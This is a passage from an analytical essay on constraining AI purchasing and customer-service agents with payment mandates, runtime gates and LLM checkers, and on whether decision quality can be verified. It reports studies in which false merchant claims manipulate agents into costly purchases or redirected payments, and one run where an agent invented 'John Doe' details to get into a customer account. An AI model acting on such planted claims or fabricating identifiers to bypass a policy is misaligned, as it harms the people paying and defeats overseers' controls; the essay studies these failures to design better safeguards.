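Signatures protect a purchase from the moment of signing, but the agent reads the merchant's text and makes its choice before then. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed AP2 assuming that attackers cannot forge signatures or substitute mandates. They still found 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five ways they expected companies to set up the protocol. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They concluded that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information it was based on.

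Some of these manipulations leave evidence that ordinary code can check. Louck and colleagues stop an agent from looking up another customer's payment details by giving it a single-use token for whoever is logged in. The agent has no way to name a customer, so an instruction to look up someone else has no effect.

To counter the second manipulation, their program records each product and price when the merchant displays it, then compares the signed cart with that record. If supplier A lists a printer at €180 but the cart charges €210, the program rejects the cart. It also rejects products the merchant never displayed, excessive quantities, payments to a different merchant and totals that don't add up. These checks don't require interpreting the merchant's wording, and they blocked no legitimate purchases in the tests.

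The checks cannot catch the third manipulation. If a false claim persuades the agent to buy the €480 printer, the listing and the cart both show a €480 printer. Louck and colleagues ran their checks on 68 carts produced by successful manipulation of this kind, and the checks accepted all 68. The checks were working correctly, because each cart accurately recorded what the agent had chosen, even though the choice was bad.

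The sample agent in these tests had no constraints in its mandates, so Louck and colleagues also worked out which attacks in a further set of successful ones AP2's constraints would have blocked. A list of approved payees would have stopped all 634 attempts to redirect a payment. A limit equal to the displayed price would have stopped all 534 inflated prices but none of the 597 cases where the merchant added an extra item without changing the total.

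A tight enough limit would also have prevented all 567 cases in which the agent bought a more expensive product. The firm could likewise set a €200 limit for printers, which would rule out the €480 model. But someone would first have to find out that a suitable printer costs less than €200, which is a large part of the work the firm wanted the agent to do. The general €500 limit requires no such research, but it allows both printers.

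### Asking the user about the dearer product

When the cart is consistent and within the limit, the remaining option is to show the choice to the user. Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask for confirmation whenever it picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request, unless the user has set a budget. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts.

The rule also triggers unnecessary questions. In 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right one, it required confirmation in all 16 that had no budget and in none of the 8 that had one. Louck and colleagues conclude that users can avoid the extra questions by stating a budget, without losing any protection.

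That conclusion is hard to accept for the purchasing agent. Under the rule, a budget is permission to spend up to the limit, which the firm has set at €500 per order. The agent could therefore buy the €480 printer without asking anyone, even if a false claim had led it to choose that printer. But a budget is the most the firm is prepared to pay, which is often far more than it needs to pay.

The rule also doesn't catch a poor product promoted at the lowest price, because it checks only for extra spending. And it gives no protection if the user approves every request without reading it.

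### Poor choices without an attacker

In the control trials on uAgents and CoralOS, where the listings contained no false claim, the agents never switched to the more expensive product. Google's assistant also chose the cheaper product in all 12 of its control trials. None of these experiments shows that agents usually buy badly when nobody interferes, but the control decisions were easy, with a clearly cheaper product that met the request.

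Agents can do much worse on harder decisions. Paliskara and colleagues simulated research teams whose agents nobody tried to manipulate. When each researcher had a separate Claude agent, the teams still got far less from their computing budget than they could have.

Those agents were sharing out computer time, and much of their difficulty was in coordinating with each other, so the result can't be used to estimate how much a single purchasing agent would waste. It does show that agents can spend a limited budget badly even when no one is attacking them, so a firm that relied on blocking manipulation would still have that problem.

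### A thousand steps at 0.1 per cent

ITWeb reported Garman's warning about long tasks, which was based on an assumed error rate of 0.1 per cent per step. How much a gate improves the odds depends on how many of those errors break a rule.

Let e be the total error rate per step and r the rate of errors that break a rule. A perfect gate stops the rule-breaking errors, which leaves an error rate of e − r. If errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without any of the remaining errors is (1 − e + r)¹⁰⁰⁰.

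| Share of errors that break a rule | Error rate left | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 36.8% |
| One in ten | 0.09% | 40.6% |
| Half | 0.05% | 60.6% |
| Nine in ten | 0.01% | 90.5% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

These figures assume a favorable case for the gate, in which the agent replaces every blocked step with a correct one. Even then, if half the errors are poor choices that break no rule, about two in five long tasks will contain a mistake.

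The share varies with the kind of work. In the coding tests by Feng and colleagues, for example, only about 37 per cent of GLM-5.3's insecure runs contained a forbidden action.

In a similar example, Bice told Computertrends that an airline could have 1,000 stranded passengers if an agent made 100,000 booking changes a day and got 1 per cent of them wrong. A rule against cancelling a ticket before the passenger has another seat would prevent some of those cases. But the agent could still move a passenger to a flight with two connections and a night in an airport when a direct flight that afternoon has seats. The passenger would have a ticket throughout, so the change satisfies the rule and the gate allows it.

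Accuracy in booking a flight or choosing a supplier includes picking the right one as well as keeping the constraints, and a gate that allows both good and bad choices doesn't make the good ones more likely. AWS overlooked this distinction in its announcement. According to TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, AWS said that the "accuracy" Greenlight gives agents means "they can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

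### When limiting the loss is enough

AP2's designers could reply that mandates were never meant to ensure good choices. A company credit card with a €2,000 limit caps an employee's spending but doesn't stop them from buying an overpriced printer. To get good purchases, the company relies on other things, such as the employee's judgment and a manager who reads the receipts. Similarly, AP2 is presented only as a way to limit the consequences when an agent fails to make the best choice.

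The reply is fair to AP2. It also gives the firm a way to tell when a mandate is enough by itself, which is when the firm would benefit from using the agent even if the agent always made the worst permitted choice.

Suppose the agent saves the firm ten hours of staff time a month, worth €300, and that an employee would have chosen the cheapest suitable printers. If the mandate allows four printers and lists only models the firm has found suitable, priced from €180 to €220, the agent can waste at most 4 × €40 = €160. The firm therefore gains at least €140 that month and doesn't need to know whether the agent is good at buying printers.

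If the list includes the €480 printer, the agent can waste €1,200 to save €300 of staff time, even though the spending limit and the proof are the same as without it. Using the agent might still be worthwhile, since it might always buy the €180 model, but the firm would need evidence about how it chooses.

A limit can also be enough if the firm can undo bad choices cheaply. If supplier A takes back unused printers within 30 days and someone compares prices every week, the firm can recover most of the €1,200. Without such a review, the waste could continue until the mandate ends. An agent that wasted €1,200 a month from March to June would cost the firm €4,800, and the gate would not block any of its orders.

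Limiting the loss is least adequate when the principal delegates mainly to get a better choice. Someone who asks an agent to find the best health insurance for under €300 a month could easily pick a policy at that price without help. If the agent returns a €290 policy with poor cover, it has kept to the mandate, but the user has gained almost nothing from using the agent.

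## What happens to an agent's work when its constraints are enforced?

When the gate blocks the €90 order on 30 March, the agent receives a refusal and has to decide what to do next. It might wait two days and order on 1 April, find something for under €70, ask someone at the firm, give up, or send the same order over and over. All of these comply with the mandate, but some are much more useful to the firm than others.

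To find out which of these will happen, the firm has to run the agent with the gate in place. It can replay a log from before it had the gate and count the orders that the gate would have blocked. But those orders went through, and everything the agent did afterwards depended on that, so the log can't show what the agent does after a refusal.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) suggests why a refusal might lead an agent to make mistakes. If refusals are rare in a model's training data, a refusal puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make a mistake, and each mistake makes the situation less familiar. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, and none of the 38 studies it surveys tests it directly.

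### Safe success and unsafe success

Suppose the firm gives its agent 100 purchasing tasks without a gate, with these results.

| | Kept every constraint | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 40 | 25 |
| Did not complete it | 30 | 5 |

The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task, here 65 per cent. The safe success rate is the share in which it also keeps every constraint, here 40 per cent. The unsafe success rate is the remaining 25 per cent, in which it completes the task but breaks at least one constraint. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) define the three measures this way in *The Verifier Tax*. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) confusingly calls safe success "utility", a term other researchers use for success of any kind.

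A gate that enforces the constraints exactly leaves nothing in the right-hand column. It doesn't interfere with runs that already comply, so the 40 safe successes remain, apart from chance variation. The overall success rate falls from 65 to 40 per cent if the agent fails after every refusal, and rises to 70 per cent if it recovers and completes the task every time. The safe success rate doesn't fall in either case, so a clear fall in that rate would suggest that the gate is blocking permitted actions.

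### A language model as the checker

Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop under a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. They tested three agent designs on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, using two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the first design, the model calls tools directly. The second adds a planner and a checker that reviews each proposed action, and the third also puts the policy rules in the checker's prompt. They ran each task three times with every combination of model and design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

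The checker caught up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, yet the safe success rate was below 5 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and task type. Sah and colleagues conclude that checkers detect violations well but agents struggle to find a permitted alternative. The comparison with the design that had no checker makes that conclusion less clear.

| Model and tasks | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, checker with policy | Safe success, checker with policy |
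|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was already close to zero without a checker, and adding one didn't lower it in any row. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". They give the evidence their lowest grade of certainty, partly because nobody has replicated it.

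Many of the violations came from made-up identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent got into an account. The checker would probably have allowed the search too, because it was prompted to approve every tool that looks up a customer. Sah and colleagues' later audit counted such searches as violations. A checker can therefore catch nearly everything it is designed to catch while most of the successful runs still break the policy.

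Sah and colleagues use the 94 per cent figure inconsistently. In their results, it is the share of forbidden proposals that the checker rejected (94.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks). In their introduction and conclusion, it is a share of episodes, or complete runs. None of their tables contains the figure, but their intervention counts fit the first meaning much better. They list 188 interventions for one checked design and 157 for the other, out of 345 retail runs each.

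The recovery figures should also be read with care. Sah and colleagues define recovery as the share of runs with at least one intervention that succeeded, whether safely or unsafely. They report 21 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, only slightly below the model's 23.3 per cent success rate across all airline runs with the same checker. The "near 0%" for retail is based on three rejections under the safety rules, none of which led to success. After rejections on other policy grounds, the model succeeded in about 17 per cent of retail runs.

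Across both checked designs, agents succeeded in 21.3 per cent of runs with no rejection or tool error and in 18.7 per cent of runs with a rejection but no tool error. So these agents usually failed whether or not the checker rejected anything.

The checker also differed from a gate in two ways. It was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt, and after three rejections in a row the system let the last proposal through. That happened in only 28 runs, so it hardly affects the rates, but it means the system could not guarantee that a rejected proposal would be blocked.

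The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The checked designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct design, because the model also had to plan and check, and each call included a longer history. A gate written as ordinary code uses no tokens for checking, though the agent still uses tokens when it retries.

### When blocking raises the success rate

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a very different result for gates, four short programs that check each proposed change against the database. On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the gates raised the success rate of OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A larger set of new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

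Gates raised success because the airline's tools otherwise carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports no error, but the database is now wrong and the run fails. Such silent errors made up 78 per cent of the failures without gates. Blocking the cancellation keeps the database correct, and if the agent should have refused the customer, it may have nothing left to fix.

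In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without them succeeded in at most one of 16. The gates read the booking record, so the customer's false claims don't affect them.

The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. In the shop version of the benchmark, the tools already refuse many forbidden requests, so there was little left for gates to prevent. Success there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent on eight tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the fall came from a bug that blocked corrected requests.

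Reddy and colleagues did not formally verify their gates, and a gate that crashes lets the request through. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to choose them. However, the more capable GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, in a test they have not repeated.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar pattern with gates compiled automatically from the written policy. On airline tasks, the agent made about a third as many changes overall, and forbidden changes fell from 234 of 353 to 3 of 116. The agent also became more likely to complete the same task several times in a row. On retail tasks, the share of forbidden changes fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent, but success did not clearly improve.

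*LEANGUARD*, whose proof covers the gate's whole decision to allow or refuse a call, tests the gate on τ²-bench with five Qwen models. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 changes that the formal policy forbids, and with it they made none. Success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the gate reported only that it had not carried out the call, and to 70.9 per cent when it also gave a reason. The fall to 70.9 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. Only 28 of the runs without the gate contained any of the forbidden changes, so blocking them could not have raised success by much.

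### What the agent learns from a refusal

The *LEANGUARD* tests compared blocking an agent's call with and without giving a reason, which consisted of the rule the call had broken and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents later corrected 48 blocked actions when given a reason and 34 when not. Four of the five models also completed more tasks with a reason, but the largest model completed fewer.

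Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, varied the message more systematically. In their scenarios, after the agent had looked at a computer system, something changed that made its planned action unsafe. A guard blocked the action, and the agent then chose what to do. Trying again was never safe. The results are pooled across four small models.

| What the agent was told | Unsafe retries |
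|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record has changed, with its current contents | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current contents | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

The guard blocks the same actions whatever message it returns, so a better message mainly reduces wasted attempts. For the purchasing agent, "This order is €20 over the monthly limit, which resets on 1 April" is more useful than "order refused", because the agent can work out from it that it can wait or buy something cheaper.

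The gate could also suggest a permitted order. *LEANGUARD* describes a search that makes small changes to a blocked call and proves that the policy allows the result. It found a permitted version for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, usually in about two milliseconds. But someone has to define which changes preserve the user's intention. Cutting a €90 order to €70 helps if the firm can manage with less paper, but not if it needs one particular cartridge that costs €90.

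In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), guidance from a trusted source after a refusal substantially increased the number of tasks that some models completed without a violation, but other models benefited less.

### Whether there is a permitted way to finish

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 400 medical evacuations in which a planner had to send a casualty's record to a hospital. The planner tried the fastest hospital first and did not know the rules about who may receive the record. Without a gate to enforce these rules, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 77.0 per cent of runs. Adding the gate eliminated the violations but reduced deliveries to 85.0 per cent.

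The gate refused at least one action in 308 runs. The planner still delivered the record in 248 of them (80.5 per cent), usually with two extra tool calls. In the other 60, delivery was impossible because no permitted hospital was within reach.

That is much better than the language models did in the other studies, but this planner was a script written to use the refusals. If the gate rejected the destination, the script tried the next hospital, and if an authorisation was missing, it requested one. The result shows what is possible when refusals are exact and the agent can respond to them appropriately.

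Kekatos and colleagues also tested a small Llama model, with only 12 runs in each condition. The model never reached a forbidden state with the gate in place, but the gate blocked an average of 4.6 calls per run even when nobody was attacking the agent.

If the rules forbid the task itself, no message can help the agent complete it. A second *LEANGUARD* test gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything. Attacks through malicious user requests fell from succeeding in 57.9 per cent of runs to 5.9 per cent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In the telecom part of the test, where legitimate tasks required no changes, success on those tasks stayed the same.

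*Permission Denied* (2026) found that 82 of 89 programming tasks can be completed under a strict security policy, since at least one agent completed each of them. On those 82 tasks, agents succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time without the policy and 65.1 per cent with it, so the policy lowered success even on tasks that can be completed under it.

Scoring can account for part of such a loss. In two tasks, agents complied by building a required tool in their own workspace, but the original test checked for it only in the usual place and marked them as failures.

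### Where the figure of 29.3 per cent comes from

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo through a monitor. At least one of five general rules flagged 36 of 123 legitimate runs by GPT-4o, which is 29.3 per cent. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 22.0 to 37.8 per cent. Zheng and colleagues cite this result when they report that formal monitors "fire on 29.3% of benign runs", meaning runs in which nobody attacked the agent. Because the monitor only checked recorded runs, the figure doesn't show that enforcing the rules would spoil almost a third of legitimate work.

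The rules required approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. But in AgentDojo the user gives only one instruction, at the start, so the agent cannot ask for approval, and none of GPT-4o's 6,899 runs contains an approval. Every payment therefore broke the payment rule, and the monitor flagged 79.2 per cent of legitimate banking runs. In τ-bench, where customers can reply, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 per cent of the 1,980 recorded runs.

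Kekatos and colleagues say they measured how often a gate might intervene, not how many tasks it would cause to fail, since a live agent could have asked for approval and then made the payment. A more precise rule, which flagged only payments to recipients who did not appear in earlier account data, reduced the share of legitimate banking runs flagged from 44.0 per cent under the general payment rule to 24.0 per cent. It also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

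Other studies checked whether gates blocked actions in the benchmark's own solution. Reddy and colleagues found that their cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked something, while their baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Both gates were ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, so a check can be consistent and still apply a bad rule. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes another gate for the airline tasks that blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions.

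Old logs can reveal such mistakes before a gate goes live. Yu and colleagues replayed runs in which an agent had completed its task without a gate, and found that one draft rule would have blocked 95.9 per cent of the calls it applied to. But some rules block legitimate actions even when they work as written. One of their banking rules allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. It stopped attackers from redirecting payments, but it blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill.

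### Equal compliance, unequal results

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that compliance and task success should be measured separately. It compared guards that check whether an action is still safe when a record has changed since the agent read it. In the purchasing example, a guard should stop the order if supplier A raises the printer's price from €480 to €520 just before the agent places it, but not if the supplier only updates its phone number.

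The strictest guard blocks an action if anything in the system has changed. The second blocks it if the relevant record has changed, and the third checks only the conditions that make the action safe. All three prevented every unsafe change in the main test.

| What the guard checks | Unsafe changes made | Harmless cases blocked | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anything has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
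| Whether the record has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Whether the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The three guards would rate equally on compliance alone, but the third completed more than twice as many tasks as the first. The proposed actions were scripted and identical for every guard, so the choice of guard explains the whole difference. However, the third guard depends most on a complete list of conditions. When Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers not on its list, it let all five through, while the other two guards each stopped three.

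Measuring only success can be just as misleading. GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7 per cent of its airline tasks without a checker, but it broke the policy in every one of those runs. The purchasing firm therefore needs the safe success rate, measured with the gate running and on tasks that its mandate allows the agent to complete. The firm should also record what the agent did after each refusal, so it can tell whether to correct a rule, write a clearer message or find a better agent.

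## Can the quality of decisions be secured as well?

The safe success rate would help the firm choose a good agent, but it is an average over past runs, whereas the proof of the spending limit covers every order the agent will place. If the firm wants an equally strong assurance that the agent chooses well, it could try to verify the procedure that makes the choices, permit only choices that are valuable enough to the firm, check each result before paying, or make someone legally responsible for choosing carefully.

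### Agents with explicit beliefs and plans

Containment verification leaves the language model's reasoning out of the proof because nobody can analyse it. People can read the reasoning of some other agents, such as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent stores its beliefs as logical statements, such as "an aircraft is approaching head-on". Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. It also has a library of plans, each with the conditions under which it applies.

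Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose BDI agents for robots in places like nuclear waste stores. The agent would make the top-level decisions, such as where to go next, because its logic is fairly easy to inspect. Neural networks would do only narrower jobs, such as classifying images.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues verify BDI agents with a model checker, a program that explores everything another program could do. Their model checker runs the agent's own code on a modified version of Java. When events could go more than one way, such as when a sensor might or might not report an obstacle, it follows one possibility to the end, then goes back and follows the others. If the agent breaks the required property on any path, the model checker reports that path as a counterexample.

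This works only if the number of states is finite, so the agent can't reason directly about exact positions and speeds. Other software first turns the sensor readings into simple beliefs, such as "off course".

### An aircraft with no good options

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft that meets another aircraft head-on. The rules of the air require it to turn right, and it does, but the other aircraft keeps coming towards it. The agent has no ordinary plans left, so it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the rules it might break, which the designers have ranked by how serious a breach is, with 4 the most serious.

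| Plan | What it risks | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Breaking the rule to turn right | 2 |
| Return to base | Hitting an aircraft | 4 |
| Emergency landing | Flying below 500 feet, hitting something on the ground, hitting an aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

The agent prefers the plan whose most serious risk has the lowest rank, so it turns left. If the other aircraft matches that turn too, the agent excludes the plan it has already tried and compares the other two. Both risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing carries two further risks, so the agent returns to base.

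The model checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any time, so the check covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It proved that whenever the agent's chosen plan risks breaking a rule, every other plan it hasn't yet tried risks breaking one at least as serious. Checking each property took less than half a minute and involved 54 states.

Unlike the proof of the spending limit, this one compares the agent's choice with the alternatives, so it concerns decision quality if one accepts the ranking as the measure of quality.

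### What "given its beliefs" leaves out

The planner supplied the labels on the plans, and the sensors supplied the belief that an aircraft was approaching. If either is wrong, the agent can make a terrible choice while following its ranking perfectly. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) therefore say in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

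Proving anything about the world takes extra assumptions. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) verified a robot that searches a small grid for an earthquake survivor. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. To prove that it actually finds the survivor, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays still.

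Even accurate beliefs may not be enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), a robot simulates each possible action and rejects those with worse outcomes for people, then those with worse outcomes for itself. The model checker checked every combination of four possible outcomes for each of four actions, and proved that the robot never selects an action it predicts will end with a person in a hole unless it predicts the same for every other action.

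Dennis and her colleagues also simulated the robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might walk towards the hole. One person never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72 per cent. Neither was in danger at the start, so the robot moved to the safe square nearest its goal, in the far corner, which put the hole between it and the second person. The robot followed its ranking at every step, but it could not foresee that its first move would leave it unable to help.

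The firm could have a BDI purchasing agent with the rule "order the cheapest printer that you believe is suitable and in stock". A model checker could prove that the agent follows this rule for every combination of beliefs about the printers on a list. But if supplier A's website falsely lists the €180 printer as sold out, the agent will order the €480 one, and the proof will still hold.

The ranking itself may also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, point out that one of their earlier proofs showed that a robot followed its ethical preferences, but not that those preferences matched the values of the people concerned.

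### Why this does not work for a language model

A model checker needs beliefs it can read, a list of plans and a known rule for choosing between them. A language model has none of these in a usable form. It calculates its output from billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which of them represent "the €180 printer is in stock". It can write out reasons for its choice, but the same calculation produces those reasons, and they may not be what led to the choice.

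*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey comparing the older kind of agent with the new, asks whether a language model can have beliefs and desires or only simulate them. Verification doesn't depend on the answer. A simulated belief would be enough if it were stored where a program could read it and the agent's choice followed from it by a known rule. Dennis and Fisher accept that current methods may not be able to formally verify ethical reasoning learned entirely from data, and suggest testing it instead.

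*Contemporary Agent Technology* describes hybrid systems in which a language model interprets text and updates the agent's beliefs, while a BDI structure organises its goals and plans. The purchasing firm could similarly have a language model read the suppliers' websites and fill in a table with each printer's price and whether it is suitable. A short program would then pick the cheapest suitable printer, and the firm could verify that program as thoroughly as its gate.

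This would rule out one kind of mistake, in which the table is right but the agent buys the more expensive printer. But most of the judgement goes into deciding which printers are suitable, and the language model would still do that without verification.

### Choosing the limits with the agent's bias in mind

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which the principal doesn't trust the agent's motives, can't inspect its reasoning and can't pay it more for better choices. The principal can only decide which choices to allow. The theory is usually traced to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, which *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) credits with setting out the basic tension. A wide range of permitted choices lets the agent use what it knows, but also gives it more room to pursue its own aims.

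An AI agent may not have aims of its own in the way an employee does. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified training objective can still pull an agent away from what its principal wants. The theory only requires that the agent's choices lean in some direction.

Suppose the right price for a printer depends on what a department needs, which only the agent knows, and is equally likely to be anything from €100 to €500. The agent prefers premium models and always wants to spend €100 more than the right price. Each euro spent above or below the right price costs the firm one euro, either in wasted money or in a printer that isn't good enough.

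| Price limit | Average loss per printer |
|---|---|
| None | €100 |
| €500 | €87.50 |
| €400 | €75 |
| €300 | €87.50 |

With a limit of €400, the agent still overspends by the full €100 whenever the right price is €300 or less, which is half the time. In the other half, it buys a €400 printer, which is €50 away from the right price on average. A lower limit prevents more overspending but leaves more departments with printers that are too basic.

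If the agent's bias is at most €200, the best limit here is the highest right price minus the bias. If the agent wanted to spend only €20 too much, the best limit would be €480. This is an example of a general result in the theory, that a principal should allow more freedom to an agent whose aims are closer to its own.

So a well-chosen limit can improve the agent's choices as well as cap the harm. But here it recovers only a quarter of the loss, and the firm has to know how biased its agent is and what its departments tend to need to find the right limit.

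### A rule that secures half the value

Kleinberg and Kleinberg ask how much a principal must lose by leaving a search to an agent with different interests. In their model, the principal first announces a threshold θ. The agent then finds n options, each with one value for the principal and another for the agent, and proposes one. The principal never sees the others, and accepts the proposal only if its value to the principal is at least θ.

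They prove that a suitable threshold θ always gives the principal, on average, at least half the value of the best of the n options, whatever the agent prefers. This θ is the median of the best option's value, so the best option exceeds it about half the time.

Suppose the purchasing agent collects ten independent offers for the same printer. Each would save the firm between €0 and €100 compared with its usual supplier, with all amounts equally likely. A company that earns commission from suppliers built the agent, which always prefers the offer that saves the firm least. If the firm accepts no offer, it buys from its usual supplier and saves nothing.

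| What the firm accepts | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Any offer within the mandate | €9 |
| Offers that save at least €93.30 | €48 |
| Offers that save at least €80 | €78 |
| The best of the ten, if the firm could see them all | €91 |

The median saving from the best of ten offers is €93.30. With that threshold, the firm gets 53 per cent of the best possible saving, even though the agent still proposes the worst offer the firm will accept.

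A threshold of €80 does much better in this case, because at least one offer reaches it 89 per cent of the time. But the median's guarantee doesn't depend on the offers being spread evenly between €0 and €100, and would hold even if nine offers in ten were worthless.

### Why it is at least half

The proof splits the best option's value into θ and any excess over θ. The best option is worth at most θ plus the sum of all the options' excesses over θ, where an option below θ has an excess of zero.

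About half the time, at least one option reaches the threshold. The agent then has to propose one that does, so the principal gets at least θ. On average, this is worth θ/2.

For the excess, take any one option that is above the threshold. The probability that none of the other options reaches it is at least a half. When that happens, the agent has nothing else it can propose, and the principal gets the whole excess of that option. The principal therefore gets, on average, at least half of each option's excess as well as half of θ. Together these make at least half the value of the best option. (If an option can be worth exactly θ with some probability, the principal may have to decide whether to accept it at that value, and one of the two versions of the rule always works.)

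In general, no threshold can guarantee more than half. If an option's value to the agent is unrelated to its value to the principal, a threshold can guarantee about 63 per cent. If the principal can also see how much the agent gains from its proposal, it can apply a stricter standard to proposals that are very good for the agent, and the guarantee then approaches 74.5 per cent as the number of options grows. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends guarantees of this kind to a large class of other search problems.

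### The threshold is itself a constraint on value

All ten offers in the example meet the firm's original mandate, including the worst. The threshold improves the result because it sets a minimum for how much the purchase must be worth to the firm, which none of the original constraints covers.

"Accept no offer that saves less than €93.30" is also a safety property, and a gate can check it by comparing the offer's price with the usual price. The firm could prove that the gate enforces this rule, just as it did for the monthly limit. Complying with this constraint is therefore part of making a good decision.

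The guarantee still depends on several assumptions that the spending limit didn't need. The firm has to know roughly how valuable the options are likely to be, and how many the agent will examine. If the agent stops after two offers, the better one will reach €93.30 only about 13 per cent of the time. The options also have to be independent, which they wouldn't be if all ten suppliers bought from the same wholesaler.

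The guarantee of half the best value on average also assumes that the agent would rather have a proposal accepted than rejected. A selfish agent has a reason to find an offer that qualifies, but an agent misled by a malicious website may not, and might keep proposing offers that the gate rejects. The firm would then save nothing. Every accepted offer saves at least €93.30 whatever the agent does, and the harm bound also holds without this assumption.

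Most importantly, the principal must be able to measure the value of what the agent proposes. That is easy when comparing ten offers on the same model of printer. To compare ten different models, the firm would need a formula that weighs speed, reliability and running costs, and the agent might find a printer that scores well on the formula but works badly in the office.

### Which results can someone check?

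A firm that has no formula for measuring value in advance may still be able to recognise a bad result afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues describe tasks partly by how hard it is to verify the outcome. A principal can safely ask an agent it doesn't trust for a mathematical proof, because a program can check the proof. Open-ended research needs either an agent that the principal trusts or expensive supervision. They treat subjectivity separately. Someone who asks for a compelling logo has to look at several attempts and explain what they like, since there is no fact to check the logo against.

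Buying a printer involves questions of several kinds.

| Question | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Is this the model the agent ordered? | Compare the delivery with the order |
| Does it print 30 pages a minute? | Test it |
| Was a cheaper suitable printer on sale? | Search again, or look through saved listings |
| Do the staff find it easy to use? | Ask them after a few weeks |
| Will it be the best choice over five years? | Nobody can check this before paying |

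Whether a cheaper suitable printer was available is the question closest to decision quality, and it is easier to answer yes than no. One suitable printer at €180 is enough to show that €480 was too much. Showing that no cheaper printer was suitable means searching the whole market again, which is the job the firm gave the agent.

Checks also cost money. If someone spends an hour checking each of four orders, the firm loses €120 of the €300 a month that the agent saves in staff time. It would make more sense to check only the expensive orders, or a few at random.

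A check also has to come while it can still change the result. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible actions, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or deleting a database. The firm can return a printer, but if its agent has told a supplier about the planned redundancies, finding out the next day doesn't help much.

### Holding the payment until the evidence is in

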